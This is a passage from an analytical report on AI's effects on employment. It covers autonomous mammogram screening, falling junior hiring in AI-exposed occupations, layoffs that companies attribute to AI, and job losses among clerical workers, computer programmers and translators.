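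The Swedish method saves time by dropping the second reader. Most of this saving isn't available in the United States, where normally only one radiologist reads a screening mammogram. To save a similar share of readings, an American hospital would have to leave many mammograms unread by any radiologist.

### Reading without a radiologist

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. All other examinations still go to at least one radiologist, and the system returns a clinic to full human reading if its results drift outside set limits. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the system could save radiologists a lot of work.

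Vara's main published evidence is a German study of more than 460,000 women, but that study tested AI only as an aid to the two radiologists reading each scan, who could choose when to use it. Whether clinics may use the new mode still depends on national screening guidelines, and the company doesn't expect clinics to switch immediately.

Certification alone seems to change little. In 2022 the European Union cleared an earlier product, ChestLink, which reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist (The Verge Today, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). Four years later, European screening programmes still report a shortage of radiologists.

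Some American hospital managers want to go further. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed it. AI would do the first reading, and radiologists would check only the abnormal results. The head of another hospital network said that when its AI gave a negative result for a woman not at high risk, it was wrong only about three times in 10,000. *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, in Radiology Business, also quotes Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, who replied that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients.

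Hospitals and radiologists both have an interest in the answer, since hospitals pay radiologists' salaries. The error rate is hard to judge without knowing how long the hospital followed the women who tested negative. Suhail's prediction goes further than the evidence, at least for mammograms that AI rates as very low risk. Katz described what the hospitals would do under different rules, not cuts they had already made. Still, the statement shows that at least one large employer sees regulation as the main protection for these jobs.

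General-purpose AI models could remove the need for a separate product for each question, but they can fail in new ways. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that Stanford researchers found AI imaging tools can produce made-up diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices based on generative AI.

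### Lessons for other professions

Gans argues that radiologists' success should make people more confident about other jobs, because their job was so clearly at risk. That would follow if other professions had the same protections, but many don't. Nobody needs regulatory approval to use a coding agent, and a company doesn't lose revenue when software writes a report that an analyst used to write.

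The shortage of radiologists matters at least as much, because AI can save some of their work without putting their jobs at risk. If a hospital needs 100 radiologists but can find only 90, and AI saves 8% of the work, the hospital needs 92 and is still hiring. An accounting firm that needs 100 accountants and has them all would have eight too many after the same saving, unless clients brought it more work.

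Content moderation, removing harmful posts from social media, has neither protection. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. A single mistake usually has minor consequences, and the platforms can automate decisions without asking a regulator or an insurer. She thinks many skilled jobs are more like radiology than moderation because their tasks are varied and mistakes have serious consequences.

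Software developers have kept their jobs without such regulation, so Hinton's error is the part of the radiology case that applies best to other professions. He inferred the future of an occupation from AI's progress on one task, without knowing how much of the working week that task took up or how much more of it people would want.

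## Fewer junior hires and few layoffs: how firms have adjusted

The best evidence that AI is displacing workers concerns people at the start of their careers. They make up a small part of the workforce, so total employment in a profession can rise even while fewer of them have jobs. Software and law employ more people than they did before ChatGPT, and American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists.

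### Young workers in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. They followed the full-time staff of a fixed set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers, accountants and paralegals are in the most exposed group, and lawyers are in the second most exposed.

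Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three.

The study's headline figure of 19% combines these two changes. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had kept pace with less exposed ones, every 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead there are 89, or 19% fewer. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed at these firms fell by only about 2%, so the main change was in the kind of work young people did.

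Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 10%. If demand for these occupations had collapsed, experienced staff should have lost jobs too.

Developers show the same split by age. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, showed in October 2026 that employment had fallen about 20% among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among those slightly older, and grown among the rest. Customer service follows a similar pattern, but age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI.

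The gap was 15% when the researchers first measured it in July 2025, and it is still growing. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month of decline in a row. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat.

### How slower hiring shrinks the youngest group

After 2022, hiring of young people fell further in occupations exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. The rate at which young people left their jobs also fell, by at least as much in the exposed occupations.

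A modest cut in hiring can shrink the youngest age group quickly because its members soon grow out of it. Suppose a firm has 200 analysts, hires ten 22-year-olds a year and keeps them all until they are at least 26. It has 40 analysts aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring seven a year instead, after four years it has only 28, a fall of 30%. If nothing else changes, its total staff falls by just 6%, to 188, without any layoffs.

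As firms hire fewer junior workers, they should later have fewer slightly older ones. This may already be happening. In the July data, employment of people aged 26 to 30 in highly exposed jobs was 2.1% lower than a year earlier, though employers hiring fewer people in their late twenties could also have contributed to the fall.

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar pattern in the government's household survey. They looked at people aged 20 to 24 who were entering the labour force, for example after college. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the share who went straight into a job instead of becoming unemployed fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023, while in the least exposed it held steady. Young people already in exposed jobs did not become unemployed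 more often than before.

The effect on national unemployment has been small. The share of young people working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone behind that decline had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points.

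Atkinson and Yamco also explain why unemployment rates for individual occupations can miss graduates who never find a job in their field. The survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, so a computer science graduate who worked in a café and never finds a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed. These figures are good evidence against a wave of layoffs, but weak evidence about whether graduates are finding their first jobs in the exposed occupations.

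### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and technology companies had already hired heavily during the pandemic. Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in junior hiring, because new staff learn less when their colleagues are at home.

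Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The data come from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

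| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18% | −25% to −11% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% | −26% to −10% |
| Remote work | −15% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9% | −20% to +1% |
| All three | −8% | −19% to +3% |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. A better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

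Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by November 2022, reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 points are a decline from the pre-pandemic level.

Over-hiring by technology companies cannot explain most of the gap, which barely changes when the researchers leave out computing occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. These results also count against the change in the tax treatment of research spending as an explanation, though that change complicates the estimates for coders.

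Studies disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which exposure to remote work accounts for the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP records and found that exposure to AI, not remote work, predicted it. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, and it is unclear which data are more reliable on this point.

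Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate in half. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or employers wanted fewer graduates for some other reason, the smaller estimate is the better one. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The two effects are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with a degree.

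The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. SIEPR notes that AI could do little in 2022, and that two studies found hiring in exposed occupations already falling before ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the ADP study, using a broad set of controls, found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier declines probably had other causes. By 2024 AI was much more capable and more firms were using it, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline.

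Among young workers, employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no such pattern in occupations where people tend to use it to learn, check their work or improve a draft. This difference is hard to explain without AI, since interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce it, although the jobs that are easiest to hand over to AI may have been declining anyway.

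### How well the finding holds up elsewhere

The ADP firms are larger than average and have grown faster than the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP records, but only about 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where it could have been zero.

However, the two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster. The finding therefore looks more reliable for the industries that employ many developers and lawyers than for the economy as a whole.

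The results are also less stable when the researchers compare jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of some firms doing badly. The first version of the study found a relative decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed occupations. With newer data, corrected occupation codes and the same rules for choosing firms, the decline is about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed group has stayed at 10% to 12%.

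### Firms that adopt AI

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the effect should be larger at firms that use it. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger tested this with American résumés and job adverts, treating a firm as an AI adopter once it advertised for people to build AI into its work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, and adverts for junior jobs increasingly left out tasks that AI can do.

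Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses the same definition of an adopter but gets a more favourable result for juniors. It found that since October 2022 total headcount had grown 27% more at adopters than at other firms, senior headcount 31% more and junior headcount 6% more. Both analyses show adopters shifting towards experienced staff, but they differ on whether adopters have cut junior jobs. Adopters were already growing faster before they took up AI, so the extra growth isn't clearly an effect of AI either.

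Evidence from Denmark raises more doubt. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same split between younger and older workers, but it was no larger at firms that encouraged AI use. SIEPR adds that a large Danish study found AI changing how workers spend their time but not yet affecting their employment, hours or earnings.

The Danish results suggest that something other than AI is behind Denmark's weak junior market. But encouragement is a poor measure of use, because people can use chatbots at work without it. Employers may also hire fewer juniors because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet. Revelio Labs favours this explanation for the fall in American job adverts. If the explanation is right, comparing adopters with other firms will understate AI's effect, because both groups have changed their hiring.

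### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Part of the fall in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries.

The ADP study, by contrast, found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. The two findings can both be right if employers pay new developers about the same as before but hire fewer of them, and those who aren't hired take worse-paid work. A study that compares pay within occupations would miss that loss. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks the Census paper strengthens the case that AI plays a role, but still considers the correction in technology hiring part of the explanation.

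American law graduates have done much better. Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* reports figures from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP) for 2025 graduates. By March 2026, 92.8% of those whose status was known had a job, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6% had a job for which they needed, or expected to need, a licence to practise.

The number of graduates with jobs fell by 7.7%, or roughly 2,700, to 32,619. Nearly all of that fall occurred because the class was 7.0% smaller than the previous one. If graduates had found jobs at the same rate as the year before, only about 250 more would have been employed.

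The largest firms may be an exception. Those with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates, 7.5% fewer than from the previous class and the first fall since the class of 2014. But their hiring fell only slightly more than the size of the class. These firms also choose many of their recruits about two years in advance, so they made many of these decisions in 2023, when few firms had much experience with AI. The effect of more recent tools would appear in later classes.

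Many law firms prefer to hire experienced lawyers. At 141 American and Canadian firms surveyed by NALP's foundation, 3,296 associates joined from other employers in 2025, compared with 3,039 at entry level. These figures don't show that AI has changed the balance, because there are none for earlier years to compare them with.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 33.4 million, and that the actual number is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million, or 4.5%, lower.

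White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The white-collar total can fall even though the number of lawyers and developers has grown, because it includes many other occupations.

The rest of the estimate depends on the trend. Growth about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than before would produce the whole 4.5% gap over the seven years since 2019. An ageing population could slow growth somewhat even without AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

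They also found that most of the missing workers were never hired, which agrees with the ADP study. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share had hardly changed.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Some companies have attributed layoffs to AI. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor examine three cases from 2026 and conclude that companies or the press used AI as a convenient explanation, which is called "AI washing".

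In February the payments company Block said it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Block offered her a large pay rise to stay, but she resigned.

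Snap, the owner of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said that it generated 65% of the company's new code. An activist investor had just campaigned for cost cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in various roles in its augmented-reality division. If AI were the main reason, more of the cuts would probably have fallen on programmers and other staff exposed to AI across the company.

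Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May and announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. The press linked the cuts to AI, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the cuts were aimed at surplus layers of management and jobs that mainly involved coordination.

These cases show that a company's explanation is weak evidence, but they don't show that AI played no part. A company that needs to save money will cut more jobs if it believes AI can cover some of the work. Takeda's account is also one employee's view of one part of Block.

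Executives have reasons to exaggerate AI's effect on staffing. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% said they had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they were already using.

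The survey counts executives, not jobs, so it cannot show how many people lost work. Still, it suggests that expectations about AI have so far affected staffing much more than AI's performance has. If the expected gains don't arrive, some of these firms will have to hire again.

Companies have rarely cited AI in their official layoff notices in New York, however. The state requires large employers to notify it before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI or automation is a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 people in the state's notices, or 0.2%.

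A company may describe the same layoffs differently to investors and to a government. Investors may reward it for using AI, whereas ticking the box could bring bad publicity and attention from regulators. The true share in New York is therefore probably higher than 0.2%, though it's impossible to tell from the filings how much higher.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs nationwide that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Even if AI caused all 208,000 layoffs, and all were in white-collar jobs, they would account for only about a seventh of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs.

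Layoffs caused by AI may also go unannounced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. This is one of the few results that point to layoffs as well as slower hiring.

### Why firms hire less instead of dismissing people

A firm that dismisses people has to pay severance, may demoralise the remaining staff, and may need to hire again if AI performs worse than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experienced employees have unwritten knowledge of the business, which a firm needs to use AI well. The firm does not lose this knowledge when it hires fewer graduates.

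Holding back on hiring is also easier to reverse than laying people off. A manager who isn't sure what AI will be able to do next year can leave a junior post empty and fill it later. This may be why expectations alone have been enough to reduce hiring.

But firms can only shrink this way as fast as people leave. A firm that loses 15% of its staff each year can cut its workforce by 10% in eight months without dismissing anyone, while one that loses only 7% needs about 17 months. American workers have been changing jobs less since 2022, which slows this method. If AI improved quickly while few people were leaving, more firms might turn to layoffs.

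### Training the next generation

Burning Glass Institute and NPower's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), based on discussions with employers, concludes that AI is increasingly automating the well-defined tasks that people starting technology careers used to learn from.

Trainees' routine work also helps pay for their training. Suppose a firm pays a trainee $80,000 a year and spends $20,000 of a senior colleague's time on teaching. If the trainee's routine work is worth $90,000, the firm loses only $10,000 a year and gains an experienced employee in a few years. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, the firm loses $90,000 a year. Once trained, the employee may also leave for a competitor that paid for none of the training.

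Each firm therefore has a reason to hire experienced people from other firms, as many law firms already do. In the example of the firm with 200 analysts, hiring seven people a year instead of ten would eventually leave it with 30% fewer experienced analysts of its own. But if every firm in the profession did the same, they could not all make up the shortfall by hiring from one another.

A shortage is not certain, because AI may help beginners learn faster. SIEPR describes a call-centre study in which an AI assistant helped novices solve 30% more problems per hour but did not help the most skilled staff. If people can become competent in two years instead of four, a profession needs fewer trainees at any one time.

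Beginners also need enough judgement to know when the AI is wrong. In a Kenyan experiment that SIEPR cites, less skilled entrepreneurs with an AI assistant earned lower profits than similar entrepreneurs without one, because they more often followed generic advice that didn't suit their business. A junior lawyer or developer who lets AI do the routine work could also fail to notice its mistakes and never develop the judgement that employers now want from senior staff.

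The outcome also depends on how many experienced people firms will need. If AI takes over much of the senior work by the early 2030s, when juniors who aren't being hired today would have become experienced, there may be no shortage. If it doesn't, firms will probably have to pay much more for experienced staff, and training juniors will be worth the cost again. New recruits would still need several years to gain experience, so the shortage could last well after hiring recovers.

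## Occupations that have shrunk: clerical workers, computer programmers and translators

If the explanations for why lawyers, software developers and radiologists have kept their jobs are right, they should also predict which occupations lose jobs. The explanations depend on four factors: whether an employer can separate the tasks AI does well from the rest of the job, whether customers buy much more of the work when it gets cheaper, whether the law requires a licence, and who is responsible for mistakes.

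American clerical workers, computer programmers and translators have all lost jobs recently, though not always because of AI.

### Clerical and customer-service workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 17.8 million office and administrative support jobs in its May 2025 survey of employers, 2.6% fewer than a year earlier. Total employment grew by 0.8% over the same period.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
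|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −4.8% |
| General office clerks | 2,510,550 | 2,464,940 | −1.8% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,737,820 | 1,706,790 | −1.8% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,455,770 | 1,373,680 | −5.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 135,280 | 127,080 | −6.1% |
| Medical secretaries | 830,760 | 961,610 | +15.8% |

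The government's household survey shows 16.2 million office and administrative support workers in the third quarter of 2026, 1.8% fewer than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*). Total employment fell by 0.4% over the same period.

The household survey, also from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), is an unreliable guide to single groups of occupations. Its annual averages show office support growing by 4.1% between 2024 and 2025, while the employer survey shows it shrinking. It also shows employment in legal occupations falling by 9.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although payrolls at legal-services businesses were reaching record levels. BLS updates the survey's population estimates every January, which can distort comparisons between years.

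Many clerical jobs were disappearing long before chatbots. Secretaries were falling behind other workers in Levanon's figures for 2015–19, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that tools such as automated phone systems have long held back demand for office staff. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that data entry keyers will lose a quarter of their jobs by 2035, and word processors and typists a third. AI may speed up these declines.

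The number of full-time customer service representatives, by contrast, grew from 1.50 million in 2000 to 2.16 million in 2023, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The number then fell by 11% in two years, to 1.93 million.

Much of this fall may be the end of a pandemic boom rather than an effect of AI. Firms had added almost 300,000 full-time representatives between 2021 and 2023, and the 2025 figure is only 2.5% below the one for 2019. Nearly all of the fall came between 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now. The employer survey shows a further 4.8% drop by May 2025, but that survey is slow to reflect changes, so part of the drop is probably the earlier fall showing up late. The ADP payroll records are better evidence that AI played a part, because they show job losses among young representatives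 but not older ones.

Customer service is easy to divide because the work arrives as separate enquiries. The National Academies describe chatbots that sort enquiries by topic and complexity and leave the harder ones to people. Suppose a call centre gets 60 simple enquiries that take four minutes each and 40 hard ones that take twelve. A chatbot that handles all the simple ones takes over 60% of the enquiries but only a third of the work (240 of 720 minutes).

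The other three questions also suggest that these jobs are vulnerable. Cheaper support doesn't give customers many more problems to report, and representatives generally don't need a licence. The company has to deal with the consequences of a mistake whether a person or a chatbot made it.

### Computer programmers

American statistics count computer programmers separately from software developers. Programmers turn developers' designs into code, test it and fix the faults, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. Their median pay in 2024 was $98,670, compared with $131,450 for developers and testers. The duties overlap in some businesses, so the same person could be counted under either title.

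Programming has been losing jobs for a long time. Fortune (2025) reports that the number of programmers rose from just over 300,000 in 1980 to more than 700,000 in the early 2000s, and has since fallen by about half. The size of the decline differs between figures from employers and those from the household survey, in which workers name their own occupation.

| Year | Programmers, according to employers | Full-time programmers, according to households | Software developers, according to employers |
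|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 394,230 | 470,000 | different categories |
| 2024 | 109,870 | 325,000 | 1,654,440 |
| 2025 | 92,230 | 352,000 | 1,687,890 |

The household figures are from FRED. The employer figure for 2008 is from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*, which reproduces national data. A third count, from Data USA's *Computer programmers*, is about 298,000 for 2024, much closer to the household survey's figure than to the employer figure.

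Between 2008 and 2024 the number of computer programmers reported by employers fell by 72%, but the number reported by households fell by only 31%. If the employers' count had also fallen by 31%, it would have been about 272,000 in 2024, some 160,000 higher than it was. Many of those 160,000 people probably still write code, but their employers now give them a different job title. If they all became software developers, they would make up about a tenth of that occupation. Changes in job titles could therefore explain more than half of the fall in the employers' count, although workers may also be slow to update how they describe themselves.

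New job titles don't explain the whole decline. The household survey's count of programmers fell by 40% between 2000 and 2011, then stayed between about 390,000 and 450,000 until 2022. By 2024 it had dropped by another 23%. Because the count had changed little for a decade, the latest drop looks separate from the earlier one. But it came before coding agents were in wide use, and the slump in technology hiring is at least as likely a cause as AI.

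Employers reported 16% fewer programmers in May 2025 than a year earlier, while the household count rose by 8%. The drop of 17,640 in the employer count is more than twice the 7,200 jobs that BLS expects the occupation to lose over the decade to 2034. Because the household count rose, much of the drop could be relabelling or sampling error.

Counting programmers and developers together avoids having to decide who belongs in which group. Their combined number grew by 0.9%, about as fast as all jobs. If every missing programmer became a developer, the number of developers grew only about 1% from other sources, compared with the published total of 2%. Including web developers, digital designers and testers, the combined number fell by 0.2%. The recent growth in software developers in the employer survey is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than it first appears.

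Separability still helps to explain why programmers have done worse than developers. When someone else has already written the design, an employer can hand the coding to AI without losing much, which makes programming a weak bundle in the economic models. Demand can't explain the difference, because both occupations produce software. Licensing and liability can't either, because neither occupation needs a licence and the employer usually answers for faults in both.

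### Translators and interpreters

Translation has the longest record of competition from AI, because machine translation was in wide use years before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, a co-author of the 2013 estimates of automation risk, studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its translation app in 2010. They found that translator employment did worse in areas where more people took up Google Translate.

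A simple comparison of areas could understate the damage, because a city with many new immigrants might both use Google Translate more and need more translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much an area uses Google Translate but has no other link to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which check for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both supported the original finding.

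Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight increase in the use of Google Translate was associated with 0.71% lower growth in translator jobs, and that the total effect was about 28,000 fewer jobs. The United States had about 78,300 translator and interpreter jobs in 2023, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. If the shortfall had reached 28,000 by then, there were about a quarter fewer jobs than there would have been without machine translation.

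The national total is less certain than the direction of the effect. Translators can work for clients anywhere, so when a company in Chicago starts using the app, the translator who loses work may live in Texas. A comparison between local areas would miss that loss.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found lower demand for second-language skills in jobs other than translation. Demand fell for every language they examined, including Spanish, Chinese and German. A hotel that stops asking for a bilingual receptionist still employs a receptionist, so this decline doesn't appear in the headcount of any occupation.

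For years the effect on translators was slower growth in their numbers. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, and that their pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time. More recently, the employer survey shows the number falling by 2.4% between May 2024 and May 2025, to 52,060. Median hourly pay rose by 1.2%, compared with 3.0% for all workers, so translators went from earning 20% more than the typical worker to 18% more.

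These figures probably understate the damage. About a third of translators and interpreters are self-employed, and the employer survey leaves them out. An agency that needs less translation can send its freelancers less work, or pay them less to correct a machine's draft, without laying anyone off. A freelancer who loses half their income this way still counts as employed in the household survey.

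The official category also combines translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with live speech. A client can paste text into a program, but interpreters often work in hospitals or courtrooms, where a misunderstanding can do serious harm and nobody has time to correct a draft. Employment could therefore fall steeply among translators while remaining steady among interpreters. Hospitals and government together provide only about 11% of jobs in the category, although agencies also supply interpreters to both.

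Legal rules protect some written work by requiring a person to vouch for it. US immigration authorities, for example, require translators to certify that their translation is accurate and that they are competent to make it. But translators need no licence and can start from a machine's draft, so one person can take responsibility for much more work than before, as a lawyer can when signing court filings.

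Demand for translation has grown as the price has fallen, because people now translate menus and websites they would never have paid a translator for. But machines do nearly all of this extra work, so it creates few jobs for translators.

### Where the four questions go wrong

The table gives answers to the questions for the three shrinking groups and several other occupations. The job figures are from the employer survey, but the answers are rough judgements.

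| Occupation | Separable tasks? | Much more bought at a lower price? | Licence? | Who answers for errors? | Change in jobs, May 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Mostly | No | No | Employer | −4.8% |
| Computer programmers | Mostly | Probably | No | Employer | −16.1% |
| Translators and interpreters | Text mostly, speech less | Yes, but machines do it | Rarely | Translator or client | −2.4% |
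| Software developers | Partly | Probably | No | Employer | +2.0% |
| Medical secretaries | Mostly | No | No | Employer | +15.8% |
| Computer user support specialists | Mostly | No | No | Employer | +2.9% |
| Sales engineers | Hardly | Unclear | No | Employer | −8.6% |
| Pharmacists | Partly | No | Yes | Pharmacist and employer | −2.1% |

Medical secretaries are the most awkward case. Much of their work is billing, claims and other office tasks that AI can speed up, and they need no licence, yet they gained 130,850 jobs in a year, almost exactly the number that customer service lost. BLS says demand for healthcare is growing strongly enough to outweigh the gains in productivity. That demand is growing because the population is ageing and chronic illness is spreading, not because secretaries have become cheaper, so the question about prices does not cover this kind of growth.

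Some of the increase may also come from changes in job titles, as with programmers. The number of receptionists fell by about 54,000 in the same year, and a clinic can easily call its receptionist a medical secretary.

The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* looks at 18 occupations that the BLS had named as likely to be affected by AI. Together they lost 0.2% of their jobs in the year to May 2025. Without medical secretaries, they lost 1.6%, for the second year in a row.

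Computer user support specialists, who help people with technical problems, do work much like customer service, but their numbers grew. Employment of sales engineers has fallen by 13.2% since May 2022, even though their job seems hard to split up because they have to both understand a complex product and persuade a customer to buy it.

Licensing explains little about which occupations in the table lost jobs. Of the seven that generally need no licence, four lost jobs and three gained them. Pharmacists and architects both need a licence, but pharmacists also lost jobs, and architects lost 3.9% of theirs. AI probably wasn't responsible for the fall in pharmacists, since the number of pharmacy technicians fell by 3.3% as well, which suggests that pharmacies had less work or less money. A licence requirement can keep AI or unqualified people out of an occupation, but employers can still hire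 fewer licence holders.

A comparison of two typing occupations gives more support to the idea that rules and responsibility matter. Court reporters and medical transcriptionists both turn speech into text, but court reporters produce an official record, and many states require them to be licensed or certified. The number of court reporters rose by 1.9%, while the number of medical transcriptionists fell by 3.5%. However, the increase was only 240 jobs, which is too few to prove much.

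Of the four explanations, separability fits best, because it is consistent with customer service and with the contrast between programmers and developers. Responsibility for errors fits worst, at least in this form, because the employer is responsible for mistakes in nearly every row of the table.

### Explanations that fit too easily

Anyone who already knows which occupations shrank can answer the four questions to match. Medical secretaries gained jobs, and demand for healthcare seems to explain why, but if they had lost jobs, their separable tasks and lack of a licence would have seemed explanation enough. Such an explanation can seem right for a long time before it fails. For decades, bank tellers were a standard example of an occupation that survived automation, but their number fell by 2.9% in the year to May 2025, and BLS expects them to lose another 13% of their jobs by 2035.

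Predictions made in advance are a fairer test. BLS published its 2024–34 projections before the May 2025 employment figures came out, and it considered some of the same factors, including productivity and demand. For 19 of the occupations it discussed in connection with AI, the first year's change can be compared with the ten-year projection. Employment moved in the projected direction in 12 of them, while random guessing would get nine or ten right on average.

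BLS was right about customer service representatives and medical secretaries. So far it has been wrong about sales engineers, whose employment it expected to grow by 5.5%, and technical writers, whose employment fell 18% in one year against a projected ten-year gain of 0.9%. It also expected the number of legal secretaries to fall, but it grew by 1.1%. Some of these assessments may change, because one year is a short time to judge a ten-year projection and each year's figures share four of their six rounds of survey responses with the previous year's.

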